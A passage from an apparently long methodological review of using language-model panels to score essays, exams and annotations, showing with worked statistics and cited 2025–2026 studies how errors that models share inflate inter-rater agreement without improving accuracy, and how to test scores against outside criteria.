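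The choice of people can change the result considerably. Agreement rose sharply when Bannò and colleagues kept only 12 of their 80 trained essay raters, but this shows the effect of selecting raters, not of training them. It is a conjecture that training explains why people agreed more than models on the Chinese essays, and the other studies do not clearly support it. Professional linguists agreed less than models on translations, while graduate students agreed more than models on summaries.

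The age of the models is another plausible explanation, but these comparisons do not test it. The Chinese and Italian essay studies used older models, while the models that agreed with one another more than people did on translations and the bar exam were newer. But the mostly older models in the study by Li and colleagues also agreed more than people did on four of the six tasks. A panel's agreement may depend more on its weak members than on its average age. When Mistral 7B scored the same chatbot answers on the three scales, its own scores had an ICC of only 0.48, compared with 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that inconsistent would lower the agreement of any panel. Having current models score the same Chinese essays would directly test whether age matters.

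Detailed instructions do not guarantee agreement either. The models that scored the Chinese essays had exam guidelines and sample answers. The MT-Bench instructions labelled each band of scores from poor to excellent, while those for sentence similarity had no such labels. Guidance about the particular text may matter more. Raters can use the bar exam's official answers and *M-GATE*'s notes on intended meaning to see what to look for in each case, whereas with general criteria they have to decide for themselves. This is also a conjecture, which researchers could test by having both panels score the same texts with and without such guidance.

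## Errors that models share

Mistakes that raters share inflate Cronbach's alpha, which assumes unrelated errors, and nothing in the panel's own scores shows by how much.

### Adding a shared error to the true-score model

A fuller version of the true-score model splits the error into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *S* + *E*

Suppose each rater's score for a text is *T* + *S* + *E*, where *T* is now the quality that the scores should measure, *S* is an error that every rater on the panel makes on that text, and *E* is an error specific to that rater. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the covariance between two raters' scores is Var(*T*) + Var(*S*), and alpha includes all of it as true-score variance.

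Suppose three models and three people rate a batch of essays whose quality has a variance of 1. The models share an error with a variance of 0.5, and each model also has its own error with a variance of 0.2. The people share no error, but each has an error variance of 1.0. One model is then more accurate than one person, because its total error variance is 0.7 rather than 1.0.

Each model's scores have a variance of 1.7, and any two models have a covariance of 1.5. Alpha for the three models is 3 × 1.5/(1.7 + 2 × 1.5), or 0.96. Their average has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2/3 = 1.57, so its correlation with quality is 1/√1.57, or 0.80. The three people have a lower alpha, 3/(2 + 2 × 1), or 0.75, but their average has a higher correlation with quality, 1/√1.33, or 0.87.

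| Raters in the panel | Alpha, models | Correlation with quality, models | Alpha, people | Correlation with quality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.77 | – | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging the ratings of several models cancels only the errors they don't share, so the panel's correlation with quality cannot exceed 1/√1.5, or about 0.82, no matter how many models are added. The average of two human raters already reaches that correlation.

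The correlation between the panel's average and quality is a product of two factors:

correlation with quality = √alpha × √[Var(*T*)/(Var(*T*) + Var(*S*))]

The score table is enough to calculate alpha but not the second factor. With an alpha of 0.96, the correlation with quality can therefore be at most 0.98, but it could be any amount lower.

Many studies express the same loss as an *effective number of raters*, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, *r* is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, so three models reduce error only as much as 1.2 independent raters of the same accuracy would. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 1.4 here.

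A panel that mixes models and people can be more accurate than a panel of only one kind. The average of one model and one person correlates with quality at 0.84, compared with 0.79 for two models and 0.82 for two people, because the model and the person have no error in common. Alpha is 0.70 for the mixed pair and 0.94 for the two models, so an analyst who chose the pair with the highest alpha would choose the least accurate of the three.

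### One hundred mistakes in maths tutoring

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, October 2026) compared models' agreement with one another to their agreement with people. It used transcripts from Third Space Learning, an online maths tutoring company. For each of 100 wrong or incomplete answers, raters chose the reason the student went wrong: uncertainty, confusion with another problem, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap or a procedural slip. A sixth label, "not applicable", covered cases where the transcript gave too little information.

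Two researchers labelled the answers independently and disagreed on 29 of them. They settled those cases by discussion, without seeing the models' labels, to produce a reference set. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 received the same codebook and 17 worked examples, and each model's final label was the one it gave in most of its three runs. The kappas below count every mismatch equally.

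| Comparison | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 0.781 | – |
| GPT and Claude | 0.770 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini and the reference | 0.597 | 0.464 to 0.709 |
| Claude and the reference | 0.559 | 0.427 to 0.685 |
| GPT and the reference | 0.524 | 0.385 to 0.640 |
| Majority of the models and the reference | 0.568 | 0.430 to 0.688 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 | – |

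Given how often the raters used each label, these kappas mean that a model matched the reference on roughly 70% of the answers, and two models matched each other on roughly 85%. Two models can both be right on at most 70% of the answers, so they gave the same wrong label on at least 15%. These shared errors make up at least half of each model's errors, which is why majority voting did not help. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning effort, reached a kappa of only 0.594.

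The models' most common wrong choice was "conceptual gap" whenever another label was correct. They gave it to 61% of the procedural slips and to 35% of the cases that the researchers had marked "not applicable". Each model used "not applicable" for only 9% or 10% of the answers, compared with 21% in the reference. In one case, a student correctly stated two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The researchers declined to diagnose the mistake, but all three models chose "conceptual gap".

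"Conceptual gap" was also the most common label in the reference, at 45 of 100. A rater who picks the most common category when unsure will be right more often than one who guesses evenly among the categories, but several raters who do this will make the same mistakes. As a result, a tutoring system might reteach a whole topic to a child who had only made an arithmetic mistake.

The researchers' kappa of 0.588 measures agreement between two individuals, whereas the models' kappas measure each model's agreement with a reference that the two researchers had discussed, so it is not a fair benchmark for the models. If the researchers settled every dispute by choosing one of their two answers, each would match the reference on about 85% of the answers on average, for a kappa of about 0.80. This figure favours the researchers, because the reference is partly their own work. A fair comparison would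 need another trained person who took no part in the discussion.

Cohn and colleagues chose more cases from the categories that were hardest to tell apart, which probably lowered agreement with the reference. Only six answers were procedural slips, so the 61% comes from only 18 labels. The researchers initially disagreed with each other, so some reference labels are debatable. Where the reference is wrong, models that agree on the right label appear to share an error.

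### The disputed answers in the bar exam

In the Thai bar exam, the models share a tendency that may not be an error. It appears in the three answers to the second question that Examiner A marked far lower than Examiners B and C did. Those answers account for most of the gap in consistency between the panels.

The question concerned when a company is bound by a director's dealings with outsiders. The official answer relies on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception that protects people who act in good faith. All three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing that section, although the first covered much of its substance. Under the grading regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The regulation has no rule for answers that fail to cite the relevant section.

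For that first answer, A treated the omission as decisive and gave 1 point. B and C treated it as a minor flaw and gave 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT called the reasoning acceptable and gave between 5.5 and 6. All six raters noticed the missing section, so they disagreed only about how much it mattered.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then looked at how their full panel of 26 models scored the three disputed answers.

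| Average score on the disputed answers | Examiners | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | A (1.3) | 1 |
| Between 3 and 5 | – | 3 |
| 5 or higher | B (6.7) and C (7.2) | 22 |

The researchers classify the 22 models as agreeing with the majority of examiners. GPT-5.4 Nano, the only model that gave low scores, gave two of the answers 1 point or less but the third 5.5, so no model consistently reproduced A's reading. The pattern held across vendors, sizes and prices.

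The count of 22 depends on where the researchers drew the line. Sixteen of those models have averages within the 6 to 8 range that B and C used, four have averages just below it, and two have averages above it. Models also reached similar averages in different ways. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks because the conclusions were correct, even where it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of the three models in the middle, but it gave each of the fifteen answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average of 4.8 is not a compromise between the two readings. The 22 models also agreed less across all fifteen answers than the original three did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 compared with 0.77).

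No model read the regulation as A did, and how surprising that is depends on how common A's reading is among examiners. If a third of examiners shared it, the chance that none of 26 randomly chosen examiners would do so is about 1 in 38,000. If only 1% shared it, the chance is 77%. Finding one strict examiner among three is compatible with either rate. The three answers also raise the same legal point, so they are closer to one test of each model than to three.

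Whether the models made an error depends on what the regulation requires. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that both readings are legitimate. The official answer treats Section 1023/1 as decisive, which supports A, while the candidate's discussion of good faith supports B and C. If both readings are legitimate, no single mark is correct. If the Bar Council clarified the rule, one reading would become wrong, and either A's scores or most of the models' scores would contain a large error.

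Until then, the models' scores are a reasonable compromise in one respect, because a candidate would get a mark fairly close to the examiners' average instead of either 1 or 7 depending on the examiner. The examiners' averages for the three answers are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, and the original three models' averages are 5.7, 6.5 and 5.7.

Replacing the examiners with the model panel removes the evidence of a dispute. An exam board that saw the examiners' marks of 1, 7 and 8 would notice a gap in its regulation, but it would not notice one from the models' marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Choosing models by how well they agree with the examiners' average makes this problem worse, because two of the three examiners take the lenient reading. A model that read the regulation as A did would agree poorly with that average and probably be rejected.

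### Measured correlations between models' errors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure shared errors directly, by comparing models' answers with an outside standard and correlating the differences.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, although identifying the best model required the human labels.

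*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs. On a set of safety-related comparisons, where the three models averaged 71% accuracy, the correlation was 0.60.

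The closest match to the shared-error model comes from numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up and measured each error in powers of ten. They split the error into a part that recurs whenever a model answers the same question and a part that varies between answers. The recurring part made up a median of 91% of the error variance, so averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%. Errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59.

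| Raters | Task | Average error correlation | Limit on the effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| Three large models (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Fifteen open-weight models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |

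A higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate panel, because adding raters with independent errors helps less if they make many more errors. Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six large ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of majority votes from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.4.

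Multiple-choice tests can also show whether models share errors, because two models that are both wrong may choose the same wrong option or different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by estimating how often other models chose each option. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong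 answers than these estimates predicted.

The Colombian study also reports that at least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion because, if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 raters guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Correlations that the measurement itself creates

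Some published error correlations are high partly because of how researchers calculated them. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences, which gave about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. But all the differences for a given résumé include the same human rating, along with its error. If the human ratings had an error variance of 1.0 and the models' errors were entirely independent with a variance of 0.7, the differences would still correlate at 1/(1 + 0.7), or 0.59. The résumé task is the study's closest counterpart to essay scoring, but its correlations cannot separate errors that models share from errors in the human ratings.

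In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for the probability of 568 events and scored each outcome as 1 or 0. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for people and interprets as a sign that the models act almost as one forecaster. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who chose probabilities uniformly at random would correlate at 0.75. The result is therefore little evidence of shared misjudgement, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation.

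Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Some questions are harder than others, so even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same ones. When the researchers added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement in the leaderboard data fell sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This result may mean that the models are close to independent once difficulty is taken into account. It may also arise because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects appear hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated to one another until the team added models from other companies. Estimating difficulty from people's answers avoids the problem. When Kohli grouped items by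 how much the 100 people disagreed, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main dataset and the accuracy expected from independent models. With finer groups, it explained 13.5%.

If all the raters overrate the same difficult essays, averaging their scores will not remove the error, whether it comes from the raters' training or from the essays. The cause therefore matters little to someone who only wants an accurate average, but it matters more for deciding whether different raters would help.

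### Possible causes

Researchers have suggested that models share errors because of overlapping training text, similar training on human preferences and similar architecture, but the evidence for each is incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs of large models from the same provider (0.40) and pairs from different providers (0.42).

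Changing the instructions did not remove the correlation either. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the average correlation in Kohli's study almost unchanged, while asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested preference training directly by training three small models further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The models' average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training used only about 200 examples, so the test cannot rule out an effect of the much longer training that commercial models receive.

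Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose less similar models without knowing what makes models similar. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions to measure how much the two texts had in common, beyond what their mix of characters would explain. Pairs with less in common shared fewer errors on separate tests, even among models of similar accuracy. The relation was modest, with a partial rank correlation of −0.22, and nobody has tested whether panels chosen this way score texts more accurately.

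Using models from three vendors is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors, although it costs little. A panel that includes a person, or a model whose errors are known to differ from the others', is more likely to correct them.

### Shared human biases and correct agreement

In the example at the start of this section, people share no errors, which is unrealistic. Examiners often have similar training, and the same features of a text influence many people. If 0.35 of people's total error variance of 1.0 is shared, the average of three people is no more accurate than the average of the three models. If people share more error than that, the models' average is more accurate.

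In a rough comparison using Kohli's data, people also shared errors, but less than the models did. Ten people's labels for the same sentences had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations were between 0.33 and 0.39. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct label was the majority choice of the same group of 100 people, so a bias shared by most of them would count as correct.

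Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a possible bias of this kind. In a collection of almost 25,000 American school essays, human scores correlated with essay length at 0.71, while scores from Llama 3.1 70B, the best of five open-weight models, correlated at 0.47. The researchers conclude that people confuse length with quality more than the model does. Longer essays may also be better developed, though. In a collection of essays by English learners, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.33) than human scores did (0.18).

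All five models were harsher than the human raters on average in each of the three collections they scored. For the English learners, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about one point lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale. Even coefficients of absolute agreement cannot detect severity that all models share to the same degree on every text, because those coefficients only compare the models with one another. This severity may not be an error. Kucia and colleagues point out that the models had no information about the writers' age or first language, while human raters often adjust their expectations to both.

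Models may also have learned shared biases from people. Spiro grouped the forecasting questions by topic and found that the models overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as human forecasters had before the release of ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five topics, so it is suggestive at most. If models do inherit human biases, comparing their scores with human scores will not reveal them.

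Agreement between models can also mean that they have read the text correctly. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one dissented. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. In the bar exam, all 26 models and three examiners gave similar average marks to the twelve undisputed answers, most likely because the official answer made clear what a good answer should contain.

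Models can appear to share errors when they agree on the right answer but the reference label is wrong. Suppose models choose between two responses, each making independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Each model would appear to be wrong on about 8% of the pairs, and the apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because the models would usually agree on the right choice where the reference was wrong. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation not far above that, 0.56, for GPT, Claude and Grok, which also appeared to be wrong on about 8% of the pairs. Experts could determine how many of the shared errors were real by rechecking the pairs on which all three models contradicted the reference.

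## Testing whether scores are accurate

Comparing a panel's scores with each other cannot reveal errors that all its raters share. Measuring accuracy therefore requires a *criterion*, a standard from outside the panel such as expert marks, a known answer or a later outcome. Reliability still matters because it limits how strongly scores can correlate with the criterion.

### The limit that reliability sets

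Suppose a score is a true score plus random error, *X* = *T* + *E*, and the error has no correlation with the criterion *Y*. The error then adds to the variance of *X* but nothing to its covariance with *Y*, so:

correlation of *X* with *Y* = correlation of *T* with *Y* × √reliability

The correlation of *T* with *Y* cannot exceed 1, so no score can correlate with an outside criterion more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. In the Thai bar exam, one examiner has a reliability of 0.47 and one model 0.77. The highest possible correlation with any criterion is therefore about 0.69 for the examiner's marks and about 0.88 for the model's scores. The model's limit is higher, but the actual correlation of its scores with a criterion could be anywhere below it.

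*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports an extreme case of scores that were consistent but inaccurate. The study gave 25 language models 300 questionnaire items about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and derived five traits from the answers, such as guardedness and verbosity. Every trait had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, high enough to allow a correlation of 0.96 with an error-free criterion. But the average correlation with people's ratings of how the models actually behaved was 0.09, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Allowing for noise in people's ratings still left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero.

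A researcher who had used ratings by language models as the criterion could have missed this failure, because the questionnaire would have seemed to work fairly well for responsiveness. For that trait, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) in a single test on 25 models, so it is only suggestive.

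Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models*, call reliability a prerequisite for validity but do not test validity itself. GPT-4 scored open-ended answers from 985 college students training as tutors. Reliability was 0.73 for these scores and 0.65 for multiple-choice questions. This limits their correlation with other measures, such as the progress of the tutors' pupils, to 0.86 for open-ended questions and 0.81 for multiple choice. The higher reliability does not show that the open-ended scores measure tutoring better, because consistently giving fluent writing higher scores would also raise reliability.

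The limit also holds only if the criterion is set without reference to the scores. If experts see a model's score before they decide the correct mark, the score's random error can influence their decision, and the correlation may exceed the limit.

### Correcting a correlation for random error

When both the scores and the criterion contain random error, dividing by the square roots of both reliabilities estimates how strongly their true scores correlate:

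corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

In the translation benchmark *M-GATE*, the average scores of three models and of three linguists correlated at 0.78. The models correlated with each other at 0.83 on average and the linguists at 0.71, which implies reliabilities of about 0.94 and 0.88 for the averaged scores. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two groups to 0.78/√(0.94 × 0.88), or 0.86. The same correction changes the published interval of 0.72 to 0.82 into 0.79 to 0.90, but this ignores uncertainty in the reliabilities.

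Random error therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.78 and 1. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, so about a quarter of the stable variance in each panel's average is unrelated to the other panel's. The panels measure partly different things, and the correction cannot show which panel's scores more accurately reflect how much meaning the translations preserved.

The correlation of 0.86 is for hypothetical averages with no random error. Users of the benchmark have the actual average of three models, so it is more useful to correct only for the linguists' error. With that correction, the expected correlation between the models' average and the average of a very large group of similar linguists is 0.78/√0.88, or 0.83.

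The correction assumes that each panel's random errors are unrelated to the true scores, to one another and to the other panel's errors. It also requires accurate reliability estimates for the same kind of texts as those being scored. If all three models share a mistake that the linguists do not make, the corrected correlation falls. If both panels make the same mistake, the corrected correlation rises, and their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy.

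With few texts, the correction can produce an impossible correlation, one above 1. In the Thai bar exam, the two panels' summed scores correlate at 0.78 and their alphas are 0.73 and 0.91, so the corrected correlation is 0.96. But the confidence interval for the examiners' alpha extends down to 0.36, and using that value gives a correlation of 1.37. The correction also treats Examiner A's strict reading of the regulation as random error. If that reading is legitimate, the correction removes a real disagreement.

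Correlations, corrected or not, don't measure differences in severity. The *M-GATE* models gave scores 0.21 points lower than the linguists' on average, and the typical difference on one text was 0.69 points on the five-point scale. The models were 0.29 to 0.35 points harsher than the linguists on languages with plenty of training text, but no harsher on those with the least. Part of this pattern may arise because the researchers sampled texts by the models' own scores. Where most translations are good, a low score from the models is more likely to be a mistake.

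### A fair baseline from people

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 managers rated business advice. The ratings of two managers correlated at 0.158 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings correlated at 0.715 with the managers' mean ratings. Because averaging reduces random error, the fair baseline for Claude's 0.715 is one manager's correlation with the mean of the other 15.

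To calculate it, suppose all scores have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at *r*. One person's covariance with the mean of *m* others is then *r*, and the variance of that mean is (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives:

correlation with the mean of *m* others = *r*√*m* / √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

One manager's expected correlation with the mean of 15 others is 0.158 × 3.87/√3.21, or 0.34. The model's 0.715 is about twice as high, so the study's conclusion that the model matches expert opinion better than a typical expert does still holds under the fairer comparison. The model's correlation is also close to the 0.75 expected from the mean of a second panel of 16 similar managers.

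The size of the advantage is uncertain. The correlation of 0.715 comes from 40 pairs of scores, for ten scenarios on four criteria, and treating them as independent gives a confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.84. The correlations between managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, so no single value describes them well. The managers' average score was 4.58 out of 5, so a narrow range may also have weakened their correlations. The model's average was 3.53, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' mean. The model ranked the advice much as the managers did, but it would fail far more of the advice at any fixed standard.

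The same check weakens a claim in *M-GATE*, which notes that the correlation of 0.78 between the model panel's average and the linguist panel's average is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists. Each panel's average combines three raters, and the averages of two groups of three linguists should correlate at about 0.88. The models' average was therefore a poorer substitute for the linguists' average than a second group of linguists would have been.

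### Leaving out one person at a time

If the individual scores are available, researchers can calculate the baseline directly. They leave out one person, then compare both that person's scores and the model's scores with those of the remaining people. Neither the person nor the model contributes to the scores used for comparison.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns this design into a test of whether a model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts.

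1. Leave out one person. For each text, measure how close the person's score and the model's score are to the remaining people's scores.
2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, *ε*, which reflects the higher cost of human work.
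4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The Thai score table is too small for a proper test, but it illustrates the steps. These counts, calculated from the published scores, compare GPT-5.4 Pro with each examiner.

| Examiner left out | GPT closer | Examiner closer | Tie | GPT's share | Examiner's share |
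|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With an allowance of 0.2, GPT wins significantly only against A, so it fails the test. If the same proportions held for 100 answers, it would also win against C and pass. Failing with few texts is therefore weak evidence against a model. The allowance also lets a model win against a person while being slightly worse than them, so passing does not mean the model is better than people.

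The example also shows a problem with the target, which rewards a model for scoring between the experts when they are split. The examiners marked the first answer 1, 7 and 8. Leaving out B's 7 puts the target at 4.5, midway between the other two marks, so GPT's 5.5 counts as more accurate than B's 7, even though neither A nor C gave a mark near 5.

The paper tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. Picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results makes passing easier, so a researcher should choose the model and prompt before running the test. The test uses the remaining people's ratings as the standard, so a model that gave the right answer would score lower than a person who shared the others' mistake.

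*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to the many datasets in which no fixed group of people scored everything. It resamples the texts, draws a panel of several human scores for each, and replaces one of those scores with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human panels. About 100 texts are often enough. The tolerance for "meaningfully lower" needs to be chosen carefully because the panel average understates how much less the model agrees with people than they agree with one another. Suppose people correlate with one another at 0.60 and with the model at 0.50. In a panel of three, replacing one person changes two of the three pairs, so the mean correlation falls only from 0.60 to 0.53.

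### Choosing a standard

All these methods treat people's scores as the standard for accuracy. Other standards measure different things, and the differences matter most when experts have good reasons to disagree.

| Standard | What a close match shows | If experts legitimately disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Label that experts settled by discussion | The model follows the agreed reading | It keeps one reading and hides the other |
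| Average of several experts | The model is close to the middle of the group | It may be a mark that no expert would defend |
| Known answer | The model is accurate on that task | It settles only questions that have an answer |
| Later outcome | The scores predict something that matters | It can favour one reading if the readings predict differently |

A label that raters agree on through discussion suits a rule with one intended meaning. When a rule seems to allow two readings, as the Thai grading regulation does, comparing a model with each reading separately is more informative than comparing it with an agreed label or an average.

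Later outcomes could help to judge the raters' readings. For example, the Bar Council could study whether candidates who omit a decisive section of the law in the exam later give worse advice. But candidates who fail the exam do not go on to practise, so the study would have no outcomes for them. The quality of a lawyer's advice also depends on many things the exam does not test.

Some researchers drop texts on which human raters disagree. For datasets that listed individual scores, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, discarded texts whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1 and used the median score for the rest. This gives a cleaner standard, but the results apply only to texts on which people roughly agree. The same rule would remove all three disputed bar-exam answers, along with two or three others.

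People's ratings can also measure something other than quality. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt, and were not significantly related to the quality of the work they produced with it. However, GPT-5 scored that work, so the finding depends partly on how accurate GPT-5's scores were. Participants also rated the model as a whole, and people who mark one text against written criteria may be less influenced by their expectations and confidence.

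### Consistent models on contested texts

In *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines*, Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts (2025) studied a reading test in which Ghanaian teenagers retold a story in writing. Three people with teaching experience scored 95 retellings, and so did GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each at three temperatures. On a scale from 0 to 2, all three people gave the same score to about two thirds of the retellings.

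| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models with people, where all three people agreed | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Models with people, where at least one person disagreed | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Claude at different temperatures, where at least one person disagreed | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Claude's scores for the contested retellings were very consistent from run to run, but the models' agreement with human raters on them fell sharply. Running Claude again would therefore not have shown which retellings needed a teacher's attention.

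Some of the sharp drop in agreement was unavoidable. No retelling received both a 0 and a 2 from people, so every disagreement was two against one. On the retellings people disagreed about, even a model that always gave the majority score would have matched only two thirds of the individual human scores. But two of the people had a kappa of 0.65 with each other on these retellings, and the models diverged from both of them, so the models were evidently not just giving the majority score.

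Henkel and colleagues also report near-human agreement for GPT-4 on the full set, but the two figures they give are not comparable. GPT-4's 0.78 is a weighted kappa with the rounded average of three people's scores, and the 0.81 among people is Kendall's *W*. The people's mean pairwise kappa was 0.74. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, one person's kappa with the average of the other two would be about 0.79, so GPT-4 did about as well as one person.

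Agreement among models and agreement with people can also move in opposite directions when the instructions change. Zhang and colleagues used each of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, to produce explanations that led to the same scores people had given, then rewrote the scoring instructions from each model's explanations. Four commercial models then scored the texts with the old and new instructions. The table shows results for the two short-story criteria, with an ICC for agreement among the models and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for agreement with people.

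| Criterion and instructions | ICC among models | Tau with people |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, original | 0.883 | 0.303 |
| Engagement, rewritten with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.810 | 0.380 |
| Engagement, rewritten with gpt-oss | 0.823 | 0.391 |
| Complexity, original | 0.613 | 0.428 |
| Complexity, rewritten with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.700 | 0.512 |
| Complexity, rewritten with gpt-oss | 0.771 | 0.401 |

With the original instructions, the models agreed with one another more on engagement than on the study's seven other criteria, but engagement ranked only sixth for agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vague original wording encouraged a bias that all the models shared. Anyone who had chosen the engagement instructions by the models' agreement with one another would have kept the version that matched people least. For complexity, the gpt-oss instructions raised the models' agreement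 with one another, measured by tau, but slightly lowered their agreement with people. These changes are small, and both kinds of agreement rose on average across all eight criteria.

### Models and people against a known answer

A model can prove more accurate than people only if ratings are checked against a known answer rather than people's own scores. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) used an experiment in which online workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. Raters saw how many of the ten images on one randomly chosen page a worker had typed correctly, then estimated the worker's percentage for all 100. They also knew that the average worker scored 42.5%. GPT-5-mini received the same information as the human raters.

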